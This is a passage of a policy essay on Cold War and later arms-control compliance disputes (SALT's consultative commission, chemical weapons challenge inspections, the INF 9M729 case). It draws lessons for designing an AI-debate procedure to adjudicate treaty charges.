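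| Explained | Dismantling of an unfinished ABM radar in Montana | USSR | The US showed before-and-after photographs |
| Explained | New American early-warning radars | USSR | The US supplied technical information, and the Soviets took note |
| Conduct stopped | Growing concealment of Soviet weapons programs | US | By early 1975 the concealment no longer seemed to be growing |
| Conduct stopped | Use of the SA-5 air-defense radar to track ballistic missiles | US | The tracking ceased |
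| Conduct stopped | A net over a silo at a Soviet test range | US | The Soviets denied that the rule applied, then removed the net |
| Wording clarified | The SS-19 missile | US | Negotiators defined a "heavy" missile in SALT II |
| Wording clarified | New ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | US | The sides agreed which Soviet test ranges existed and clarified how to establish more |
| Practice changed | Late dismantling of 41 old Soviet missile launchers | US | The Soviets admitted the delay and caught up |
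| Practice changed | Shelters over Minuteman missile silos | USSR | The US shrank the shelters, then gave them up |
| Dropped | Inaccurate Soviet notice about dismantled ABM test launchers | US | The US asked for more care in future |
| Dropped | American leaks about the commission | USSR | The Soviets did not formally raise the matter again after March 1978 |

In seven of the 14 cases, the accused state changed what it was doing or the two sides agreed on clearer wording. No case ended with a joint finding of a treaty violation. The Soviets came closest to admitting one over the 41 launchers they were late in dismantling. The Americans had already decided to raise the delay when the Soviets acknowledged it. Graybeal considered this a clear violation of the commission's dismantling procedures, and the only one, but a CIA official told the senators there was no evidence that the Soviets had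 ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed.

The list is only the American account, and it dates from a time when the Carter administration badly wanted the record to look good. The administration needed two thirds of the Senate to approve SALT II, a further treaty on long-range weapons that the two presidents had signed in June 1979. Buchheim assured the senators that in every case the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or new information had allayed American concerns. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson disputed part of this, citing CIA documents. He wrote that the Soviets had falsely claimed in June 1976 to have dismantled the overdue launchers and did not finish until October. The State Department maintained that they had met the June deadline. Graybeal rejected Anderson's broader claim that the Soviets had exceeded their limits, but readers could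 not fully check the explanation because censors cut parts of it from the published hearing.

Some entries, such as the one on the long argument over American silo shelters, are easier to trust because they reflect poorly on the United States. Overall, the account is more reliable on what the two governments did than on why they did it.

### The silos and the radar

The Interim Agreement barred the two countries from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. In 1973 the United States found extra silos of a different design under construction at some Soviet launch sites. Silos for missiles would have violated the agreement, but the Soviet side replied that these were hardened posts for controlling launches. The two sides discussed the silos during 1975 and 1976 while American agencies gathered more intelligence. Early in 1977 the United States concluded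 that the Soviet answer was true and closed the matter.

The Soviets were innocent of the charge, yet they needed about two years of talks to clear themselves. Better arguments might not have shortened the talks much, because the Americans were also waiting for new intelligence about the silos' purpose. A judge forced to choose a winner in 1975 could easily have found against the Soviets. An AI debate over such a charge should therefore allow the verdict "not yet shown" and let the parties reopen the case when better evidence arrives.

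The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. The ABM Treaty prohibited giving such a system the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles, or testing its parts "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974, American observers saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles as they came down toward a Soviet ABM test range. The Soviets might have been upgrading the SA-5 or collecting data for a new defense system. Or they might have been using the radar only to measure the flight of their own test missiles, which the treaty allowed.

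The Soviets denied any ABM test and noted that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or measurement. The tracking stopped shortly after the United States raised the issue. Graybeal considered the issue potentially one of the most damaging, and cited it as proof that the commission could handle a sensitive charge without exposing sources and methods.

Nobody ever established what the radar had been for. The United States cared more that the tracking had stopped, because upgrading the SA-5 would have taken many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system. A judge would have had to decide the purpose of the tracking from ambiguous evidence, and if the Soviets had won on that point, they would have had less reason to stop.

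### The SS-19 and the undefined "heavy" missile

The Interim Agreement also prohibited converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. American negotiators wanted to stop the Soviets from replacing their SS-11 missiles with anything like the much larger SS-9, but could not get them to agree on a definition of "heavy." On the last day of the talks, the American delegation therefore announced that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest existing light missile, the SS-11, which was about 70 cubic meters. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree with this definition.

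Graybeal believed the Soviets already knew how big their next missile would be. A Soviet adviser had unofficially told an American adviser that it would be between the SS-11 and the SS-9 in size. The two sides agreed not to enlarge silos significantly. This limit kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, but the new missile, the SS-19, could still fit.

The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not complain until early 1975, because analysts needed time to measure the missile's volume and officials disagreed about how to approach the problem. The complaint was weak, as the State Department conceded in its 1979 account, because the missile went against the American statement but did not violate the agreement. The commission soon stopped discussing it and left the matter to the SALT II negotiators. As Graybeal explained, a country that negotiates one issue in two places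 is likely to "buy the same horse twice". SALT II finally separated light missiles from heavy ones by their launch weight and throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases and aims them. By then the SS-19 was in service, and SALT II classed it as the largest light missile.

A senator had put another version of the charge to Graybeal, saying that even if the SS-19 did not violate the agreement itself, it violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". Graybeal answered that only the agreed text binds the other side, and that silence in response to a unilateral statement does not mean consent. An AI judge would need the same rule. Otherwise a state could fill the negotiating record with its own definitions and have its debater cite them years later.

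### Precise wording and evasion

Graybeal thought that parties to a treaty need clear definitions of what they are limiting, as the SS-19 dispute seems to show, but he warned that too much precision can also cause trouble. If the ABM Treaty had defined testing "in an ABM mode" with numbers, the other side could have designed its tests to fall just outside them. General wording left the United States freer to challenge whatever looked suspicious. For the same reason, Graybeal was glad that SALT II did not specify exactly what counted as "deliberate concealment".

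The SA-5 case supports this. In April 1972 the United States announced what it would count as testing a radar in an ABM mode, and it exempted radars used for range safety or measurement. The Soviet explanation for the SA-5 radar closely matched this exemption. Graybeal admitted that the announcement may have hurt the American case.

This finding is awkward for AI debate, which works best when the debaters can narrow a dispute to a point that the judge can check. Precise rules produce such points, but they are also easier to design around, and capable AI systems could help a state do so. One option is to define objects precisely and conduct in general terms. A judge could then decide whether a missile exceeds an agreed weight, while the parties discuss what counts as concealment and add agreed examples as cases arise.

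American and Soviet officials added to the rules in this way with a 1978 agreed statement, which limited where either side could deploy any type of radar it had tested in an ABM mode. Ten years later the United States relied on this statement to accuse the Soviets of illegally deploying two radars near Gomel, according to instructions for American delegates in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*.

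### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet complaint that Graybeal took seriously concerned the silos of the Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile. From 1962 to 1972, American crews used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to protect silos from the weather during construction or repair. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks, and Soviet satellites could not see underneath them.

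The Interim Agreement banned "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, but did not require either side to change its current construction practices. The Soviets argued that the shelters amounted to deliberate concealment, and the Americans answered that they were there only because of the weather. In early 1977, after both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said that the smaller ones still impeded verification, and the Americans replied that they had done enough.

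The argument resumed in November 1978 in the SALT II talks, where the Soviets said the shelters made it harder to tell Minuteman missiles with several warheads from those with one. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters altogether. The two sides then agreed in SALT II not to put shelters over silos if the shelters impeded verification. The United States maintained throughout that it had never broken the earlier agreement.

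A judge could well have ruled for the United States. The word "deliberate" favored the Americans, and so did the exception for existing construction practices, although the larger shelters were new. After such a ruling, the shelters could have stayed, and the Soviets would still have been unable to see into the silos. Instead, the commission and the treaty negotiators gave the Soviets what they needed without anyone having to admit guilt.

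### The argument over privacy

Buchheim and Graybeal attributed such results in large part to privacy. In Buchheim's experience, Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to such language in public. Graybeal added that privacy let the two sides raise an ambiguous event and clear it up before outsiders decided that the agreements were falling apart.

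According to Graybeal, the negotiators who drafted the privacy rule had made clear that no commissioner could stop a government from publishing whatever it thought was in its interest. The Soviets still complained about leaks. Shortly before a special session in early 1975, at which the United States first raised compliance questions, American publications ran articles about the violations to be discussed. In March 1978 the Soviets objected that Washington had released its own paper on compliance the month before. The Americans replied that they had to keep their public informed.

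Several senators thought the public knew too little. Six congressional committees received the understandings the commission reached, but the public heard mainly that it had resolved everything. Muskie pointed out that people more readily believe an unanswered specific charge than a general assurance that all is well. Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense, had published such charges in *Reader's Digest*. Graybeal told the senators he thought Laird had stretched the facts, but the hearing was secret. The commission's secrecy also limited later scholars to "only small glimpses" of its work, according to Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*.

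The evidence that privacy helped comes mostly from two people who had run the commission and believed in it. Their reasoning is plausible, and the outcomes fit it. The Soviets removed the net from their test range while insisting that no rule required them to, which would have been harder with the press watching. But privacy also meant that few people outside government knew what the commission had achieved when a less supportive administration took over.

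### The same commission in the 1980s

The decline began under Carter. In spring 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Senate's failure to approve SALT II, the commission suspended its work on procedures for that treaty. After Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, his administration postponed the March session until May while it debated whether to keep using the commission. Everard's *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* reports that the two sides signed no agreements there during Reagan's first term.

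The Reagan administration now made its accusations in public. In *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty* (1983), the journalist Peter Pringle wrote that the administration was abandoning ten years of settling complaints secretly and with remarkable success. Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet noncompliance in 1984 and a longer one in 1985.

Explanations that satisfied officials in private did not stop their successors, or even the same government, from raising a question again. Everard recounts that an American government report of 1983 listed the SS-19 as a violation of SALT I, though the president's report of 1985 did not repeat the charge. The Soviets also returned to old questions. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) lists six Soviet concerns that American officials were preparing to answer in September 1985, including the early-warning radars that the United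 States had explained after the Soviet complaint of 1978.

The dispute over the SS-25 missile shows how the discussions had changed. SALT II, which both governments had promised to observe although it was not in force, allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. The Soviets had already used their allowance and said that the SS-25 was a version of the older SS-13. To count as one, its throw-weight could differ from the SS-13's by no more than 5%. The Reagan administration estimated that it was about 90% greater. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had counted test instruments in the SS-25's throw-weight and left guidance equipment out of the SS-13's.

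A few weight figures might have settled most of this dispute. But according to the arms-control scholar Gloria Duffy, whom Everard quotes, the United States had apparently "simply accused the Soviets of a violation" in the commission and demanded an end to the program. The Soviets did not supply the weight of the guidance equipment. An AI debate could have narrowed the dispute to the same few figures, but both governments would still have had to provide them.

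American officials also disagreed about what the commission was for. In 1985 the Soviets proposed another way to dismantle missile launchers on submarines. The CIA described the executive branch as "highly fractured" over plans for the autumn session. The State Department wanted to accept the proposal in return for new rules on bombers, which could have forced the Soviets to scrap up to 30 aircraft or an equal number of other weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly opposed any such deal, arguing that it would make it easier for the Soviets to convert old missile submarines to other military uses, and that giving SALT II more standing could imply "tacit US acceptance of Soviet violations".

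This objection has some force, because routine cooperation with a party that keeps violating a treaty can make the treaty seem to be working better than it is. But a state that only makes accusations gives up the bargaining that had ended earlier disputes. By 1988 the American position had hardened further. According to the instructions in the State Department's volume, American delegates to that year's review of the ABM Treaty, held separately from the commission's sessions, were to read prepared statements on the main charges as written, avoid technical discussions and ask the Soviets only about correcting their violations. They were also to say that a second commission session that year was unnecessary.

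The commission continued to do some work. In June 1985 the two sides reached a common understanding about simultaneously operating air-defense and ABM equipment while missiles were in flight, a problem closely related to the old SA-5 question. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) cites an article published in *Science* two months later, headed "Agreement Breathes New Life into SCC". In July 1986 the White House agreed to a special session to answer Soviet questions about American policy on the SALT limits, according to a statement at the Reagan Library (1986). The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records Reagan's claim of "extensive exchanges" on noncompliance in the commission and elsewhere.

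The commission's charter was the same in 1985 as in 1975, so its rules alone cannot explain the earlier results. Both the politics and the disputes had changed. The Soviets could switch off an SA-5 radar without admitting anything, but the largest dispute of the 1980s concerned a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that they could not quietly remove.

### Choices for an AI debate

A government may take offense if an opponent calls its AI debater a liar, even though the debater will not. It will also worry about how a concession would look in the newspapers. That is a reason to keep the exchange private while a case is open, as Graybeal recommended for the commission. A full transcript would also be more sensitive than a diplomat's notes, because an opponent could study every question for hints about what the other side knows.

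After a case closes, the parties could publish a short agreed text stating the charge, the outcome and the reason. Such a text would not have stopped the Reagan administration from reviving the SS-19 charge, but it would have let the public ask what new evidence there was. The parties should also plan for leaks, because each would hold a copy of the transcript and a confidentiality rule like the commission's would not prevent either from releasing it.

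A judge would have helped most in the disputes that the commission could not settle. In the SS-25 case, for instance, a ruling on which equipment to count would at least have broken the deadlock over the calculation. But in the 1970s a judge might have done harm by ruling too soon on the silos, or by allowing the Minuteman shelters to stay.

One compromise is to begin with private talks and go to a judge only if they fail. The judge should see the evidence that the parties file for the debate, but not the offers they made during the talks, because neither side would risk making offers that the judge could see. Many courts protect settlement offers for this reason. The time limit on the talks would be hard to set. Without one, a guilty state could stall for years, but a six-month limit would have sent the dispute over the launch-control silos, which involved no violation, to a judge long before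 the evidence was ready.

"AI safety via debate" describes debate as a zero-sum game, so an accused state's debater would gain nothing by offering to take down a net, and an accuser's debater would gain nothing by accepting a good explanation. A procedure consisting only of such a debate would probably prevent most of the quiet corrections in the table. To preserve more of them, the two governments, rather than the debaters, should have the power to close a case at any point, on any terms they like, without a finding.

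Debate could also be useful before a charge reaches the forum. A government could have two of its own AI systems argue the case in secret, one of them taking the rival's side, to see how well its evidence holds up. The debate would disclose nothing to the other state, and neither system would have a government's reputation to protect. A rehearsal of the SA-5 charge would probably have revealed the Soviet defense in advance, because the exemption for range safety and measurement was in the Americans' own statement.

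## Opening a case: the chemical weapons challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The Standing Consultative Commission, by contrast, could discuss a suspicious silo but could not send anyone to look inside. In 1992, as negotiators were finishing the convention, some people expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year, according to a chapter by the Australian scientist Robert Mathews in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006). But *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) found that no state had ever requested one, and no request appears to have become public between then and December 2026.

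An AI debate, too, can test only the charges that governments bring, so the reasons for their reluctance matter to anyone designing one.

### From the request to the report

The rules for challenge inspections are in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes both.

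The accuser sends its request at the same time to the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The request names the accused state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the treaty provisions in question. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the concern, but the treaty sets no standard of proof. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel.

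The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can save the inspection by staying away. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates.

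The treaty then sets these limits:

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council loses its power to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country | The Director-General tells the accused state which site they will inspect |
| 12 hours after they arrive | The accused state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
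| 24 hours after they arrive | The accused state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after they arrive | The accused state has brought them to the perimeter |
| 72 hours after they reach the perimeter | If the two sides still disagree, the accused state's perimeter becomes final |
| 108 hours after they arrive in the country | The accused state gives them access inside the requested perimeter |
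| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after they return to their office | They submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The accused state receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report |

The perimeter is the boundary of the area under inspection. The accused state can propose a different one, but the new perimeter must contain the whole area the accuser requested. A larger area can still help a violator, because it keeps the inspectors farther from the important buildings while they wait and offers more places to hide things.

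If the inspectors arrive 12 hours after the accused state learns the location, the state can have five days before anyone enters. During the wait, the inspectors watch the exits and can take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide around the perimeter, but they may not search people or personal cars leaving the site. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a report on a workshop of 28 experts, describes a trial inspection at a chemical plant that coincided with a change of shift. Dozens of vehicles left at once, and the inspectors could concentrate only on the large trucks.

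Five days may not be enough to remove every trace of a chemical agent. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law who also contributed to Thakur and Haru's book, cites experts who think modern equipment could detect agents in a production vessel even after extensive cleaning, though inspectors would still need to reach the vessel.

### Managed access

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate over what they may see. Under the managed-access rules, the inspected state can shield secrets unrelated to the charge. Part X allows it to remove papers, cover equipment, turn off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether a listed substance is present. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to part of the site. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the charge, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting the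 inspectors look in from a doorway.

British officials tested this in mock inspections of their own government sites. They concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access. They also found inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

The accused state can also ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random. In the workshop's fictional scenario, the inspectors entered five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory. If the forbidden work had been in only one room, they would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. Several participants thought that the inspectors should have walked past all the open doors first and then chosen five. Random choice works better for a row of identical storage bunkers, where inspectors can learn more about the rest by looking inside one.

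Chemical tests are limited too. The Technical Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyze only five to seven samples on site. To protect commercial secrets, software hides part of each result. At its strictest setting, it shows only whether the sample contains any of the most tightly controlled chemicals on the treaty's lists. The chemist can't see which chemical it is or how well it matches, and can't even be sure the machine is working. The software doesn't report unlisted chemicals at all, so the inspectors would have to send a suspected new nerve agent to an outside laboratory.

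Because of these limits, the workshop participants did not expect a challenge inspection to produce a "smoking gun". A state with filled chemical shells on the site would probably refuse entry, because refusing would do it less political damage than having the shells found. The participants expected at most a "whiff of cordite", such as a set of oddities that the accused state could not explain.

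### Three charges without an inspection

States have kept making accusations without using the procedure. *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (Tucker, 2001) reports that American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran had several thousand metric tons of chemical agents. At a 2003 conference of the treaty's members, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents. It also voiced concern about Sudan. Iran denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty, in part through the American law that implements it.

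Cuba accused the United States of violating the treaty at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Asada concluded that the United States would have to admit inspectors because it has "complete jurisdiction and control" over the base, and that Cuba would have to help them get there. Cuba could even request the inspection itself.

In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian government sites, including 76 at the Barzah research center near Damascus. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, because the information they used to choose targets would also have been enough to complete the request.

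The OPCW had inspected Barzah twice in 2017, under a separate decision of the Executive Council, and had found no sign of a violation. But inspectors arrived for the first visit 37 days after the notice, partly because Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and they did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less time to prepare.

### Why states hold back

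An accuser risks finding nothing. Asada thinks the public might take an empty result as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for a country such as the United States to justify acting on its own. Barzah suggests this fear is exaggerated, at least for a powerful state, because two clean inspections did not prevent the missile strikes. Greengarden points out that the accuser can ask again, since the treaty does not limit the number of requests. But repeated failures would start to look like harassment. After each inspection, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs.

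A request could also expose secret intelligence. An accuser does not have to reveal its sources, but the inspectors need to know where to look, and the workshop participants expected information given to the Council to leak. Greengarden considers this a small problem in Syria, where victims had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks. The videos were good evidence that somebody had used chemical weapons, but they did not show which building to search, and that information might still have come from spies or satellites.

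The accused state might then demand an inspection in return. This is a particular problem for the United States, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow. If Iran had answered an American request with its own, the United States might have had to choose between opening a sensitive site and breaking the treaty. Tucker urged President George W. Bush to promise not to use this power to refuse.

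A retaliatory inspection could also be a cover for spying. In one British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer arrived with a list of secrets to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and he or she called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

Greengarden sensibly suggests that several states make the request together, so that no single one attracts the retaliation. It also expects the Council to block a baseless counter-request, but that seems optimistic, because a Syrian request would be as hard to stop as an American one. Blocking either would take 31 votes.

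Lost evidence is a bigger problem for some chemicals than for others. Chlorine disperses quickly and has many legal uses, so finding it proves little, but it can react with wood and concrete to leave compounds that last much longer. Sarin and mustard gas can leave traces for years, as a forensic team found in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an attack. Delay is therefore a better reason not to investigate an old chlorine attack than not to inspect a suspected nerve agent factory.

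Governments probably avoid challenge inspections in large part because they have easier alternatives. A government can make its accusation in a speech, impose sanctions or, as in Syria, use force, all without having to accept an inspectors' report that might contradict it. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) reports that officials within the OPCW treated many early failures to meet the treaty's requirements as administrative problems and avoided the label "non-compliance". For Syria, the OPCW and the United Nations created special investigations outside the challenge procedure.

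The OPCW's budget is another obstacle. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the organisation was short of a quarter of its annual €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its share. Participants in the 2002 workshop noted that the budget had no separate money for challenge inspections, so a large one would mean fewer routine inspections. They did not think this should decide whether a state requested a challenge inspection.

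Most of these explanations are informed guesses, since governments rarely say why they did not do something. Tucker wrote that the American reasons in the case of Iran "remain unclear". The guesses are also mainly about the United States, although all the other members held back as well. A more general reason seems to be that the whole membership benefits when a violator is exposed, but the accuser alone takes the blame if the charge fails. The NDU Press (2018) review of a book by Busch and Pilat reports that they criticized the OPCW for not using challenge inspections, but only a member state can request one.

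### Asking in writing

Article IX also provides a milder procedure. A member can ask another to explain a suspicious situation, and the other must answer within 10 days with enough information to resolve the doubt. The member can also send its question through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours. The accused state again has 10 days to reply, and the Council passes on the answer within 24 hours. If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. If that fails, the accuser can demand a special session of the Council. After 60 days without a resolution, it can request a special session of the conference of all members. A state under suspicion can also ask the Council to help clear up the matter.

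Written questions give a violator time to hide evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a state to exhaust all consultations before requesting an inspection, although China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia have argued that it does. Members "should, whenever possible" try to resolve doubts through consultation, but this is "without prejudice" to the right to an inspection. According to the European Union, the negotiators deliberately replaced the stronger word "shall" with "should".

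Britain and Russia argued over which procedure to use after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in March 2018. Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, fell ill with his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. Prime Minister Theresa May gave Russia until the end of the next day to say whether it had carried out the attack or lost control of the agent. Russia denied involvement, asked for samples and said that Britain should have sent its questions under Article IX, which would have given Russia 10 days to answer. Britain instead asked the OPCW to check the British analysis. The OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity but did not say who had used it. In April its Executive Council rejected a Russian proposal for a joint investigation.

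After the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found another agent of the same group. This time the accusers did use Article IX, with 45 states asking Russia in writing in October 2021 what it had done to investigate the poisoning. Russia replied within days, but it sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden and complained that Germany had withheld evidence. The 45 states did not consider this a proper answer.

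Russia replied within the 10-day limit in the Navalny case. But the accuser decides whether a reply is adequate, and the accused state can disagree. A challenge inspection would not have been an obvious next step, because inspectors need a site to search and a poisoner may need only a tiny amount of the agent.

Trapp writes that the attacks in Syria and Salisbury polarized the OPCW's governing bodies. But members could still agree on rules. Bertha notes that after the Salisbury attack, they added the Novichok agents to the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals, effective June 2020.

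More recently, Russia has accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals in their war, and Ukraine has accused Russia of the same. In July 2026, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, was waiting for the Council to respond to new Russian information, according to Sputnik Arabic's *Russia Raises Kyiv's Use of Chemical Weapons at the OPCW* (2026). In November, Russia planned to present more material and hoped that OPCW experts would visit in 2027, according to Fenin's *Russia Counts on a Visit by OPCW Experts in 2027* (2026). Both reports come from Russian outlets, so they are better evidence of what Russia wants than of what happened on the battlefield.

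### Deterrence or decay

The lack of requests could mean that the procedure works. Asada sees deterrence as its main purpose, because a government that expects inspectors anywhere at short notice may decide not to hide weapons. Some evidence fits this view. India and South Korea, for instance, declared chemical weapons under the treaty after years of denying that they had any. They may have feared exposure, though they could also have had other reasons to join the treaty and disarm.

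Tucker takes the opposite view, that a right loses its force if nobody uses it. The longer states wait, the more dramatic the first request becomes, and the more evidence other governments will expect. By 2002 the workshop participants thought it was too late to call challenge inspections a normal part of the treaty.

The record fits Tucker's view better. The threat of inspection did not prevent all serious suspicion, since states publicly made grave charges against each other without using the procedure. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterward. The attempt by six governments to make consultation compulsory also suggests that an unused right is easier to narrow. The threat may still have deterred some governments, because a decision not to build a secret factory would have left no public record.

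### What AI debate would change

AI debate would make it easier to argue a case, and a small state with few weapons experts might gain the most. But an accuser would still risk damaging its relations with the other state, facing a counter-accusation and exposing its sources. Debate also cannot replace sampling at a chemical plant, so if the evidence is inside, inspectors would still need access.

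Charges that are easy to prepare could also make findings of guilt less reliable. Suppose a judge decides 90% of cases correctly, whether the charge is true or false. If states bring five true charges and five false ones, the judge will on average uphold 4.5 true charges and 0.5 false ones, so 90% of the findings of guilt will be correct. If states then add 90 false charges because they are so easy to prepare, the judge will on average uphold 4.5 true charges and 9.5 false ones. Only about a third of the findings of guilt will be correct, though the judge is as accurate as before.

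A rival could also bring charges just to harm the accused state, since each one would force that state to spend time on its defense and perhaps reveal something about its forces. The procedure therefore needs to screen out such charges without adding much to the political consequences that already keep states from making true ones.

One filter is a quota, such as three charges a year for each state. The convention has no quota, which Asada counts among its strengths. In a treaty between two rivals, however, a small quota would prevent an excessive number of charges and could make them seem more routine, because each state would have a regular allowance. But a violator could stage suspicious, innocent activity to make the other side waste its charges. A state that wins a case should therefore get that charge back.

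Fees seem less promising. Under Article IX, an accuser may have to pay some of the costs of an abusive request. A fee would do little to deter a great power, but it could deter a poor state with a good case. The procedure could instead require an accuser whose charge fails to open a similar site of its own. That would discourage frivolous charges, but it would also guarantee the retaliation that seems to discourage serious ones.

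A vote can screen charges only if enough voters have no stake in the outcome. The rule that 31 members must vote to stop an inspection screens out almost nothing, but if 31 had to vote to start one, a violator with 11 allies on the Council could block it. If two rival states are the only members, there are no neutral voters. The judge could instead read one short statement from each side and dismiss charges that are plainly empty. A brief exchange might be enough, since almost all of the benefit of debate in the May 2026 experiment with code and puzzles came from the critic's opening statement. Doubtful charges should go forward, because a true charge may look weak before anyone has inspected the site.

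The procedure could also open some cases automatically. The workshop participants thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the treaty, but they struggled to find a way to start. They thought that a trivial request would be counterproductive, and that one without a real foundation could do as much damage as having no inspections at all. If the treaty required each side to choose two cases a year, neither side would have to claim a suspicion. A state with a real concern could choose that case without announcing its concern, and both sides would practice the procedure before a crisis.

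This seems the best filter for ordinary doubts, with a small quota of additional charges for urgent ones. The treaty should fix the number of automatic cases but not their subjects or dates. The Council ordered two inspections a year at Barzah by name, so Syria always knew where the inspectors would go. In an automatic case, the choosing state should be able to keep the site secret until 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, as Part X allows.

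## Showing evidence without exposing its source: the 9M729 missile

A government that accuses another of breaking a treaty has to decide how much evidence to show, because evidence that gives others a reason to believe the charge can also reveal to the accused how the accuser found out. From 2013 to 2019 the United States faced this choice over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that it said violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States never showed its main evidence to Russia or the public, Russia never admitted a violation, and the treaty ended.

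### What the United States disclosed

American diplomats first raised concerns about the missile with Russia in 2013. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly beyond the treaty's 500-kilometer limit, but did not name the missile. President Barack Obama wrote to President Vladimir Putin to propose talks.

| Date | What the United States made public | Russia's position |
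|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia had a ground-launched cruise missile of banned range | Denied it and said the United States had offered no evidence |
| Late 2017 | The missile was the 9M729, from the Novator design bureau | Acknowledged the missile but denied that it had a banned range |
| November 2018 | Russia had split the tests between two kinds of launcher | Apparently said that the long-range tests were of a different missile |

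The two governments hardly used the treaty's Special Verification Commission. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that the United States called a meeting in Geneva in November 2016, the commission's 30th session and its first in 13 years. Afterward, the State Department announced only that the meeting had taken place. Another session in December 2017 did not settle the dispute either. Either side could have called a session sooner, so both shared responsibility for the long gap.

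The United States told Russia more in private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), American officials said they had given Russia the Russian internal name for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Podvig and Woolf think Russia could almost certainly tell which missile the Americans meant. But these details only identified the missile, and the test coordinates would not convince a third party that it had flown farther than the treaty allowed.

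The Obama administration also seems to have made serious talks conditional on Russia admitting the violation. Russia said it had no detailed information about the charge, so it could claim, sincerely or not, that it did not know what it was supposed to admit or correct.

In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the treaty. A White House statement says President Donald Trump gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

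### One missile or two

Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account of the charge at a press briefing in November 2018. As Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, explained, the treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The American case therefore consisted of three claims:

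- Russia had tested a cruise missile to well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher.
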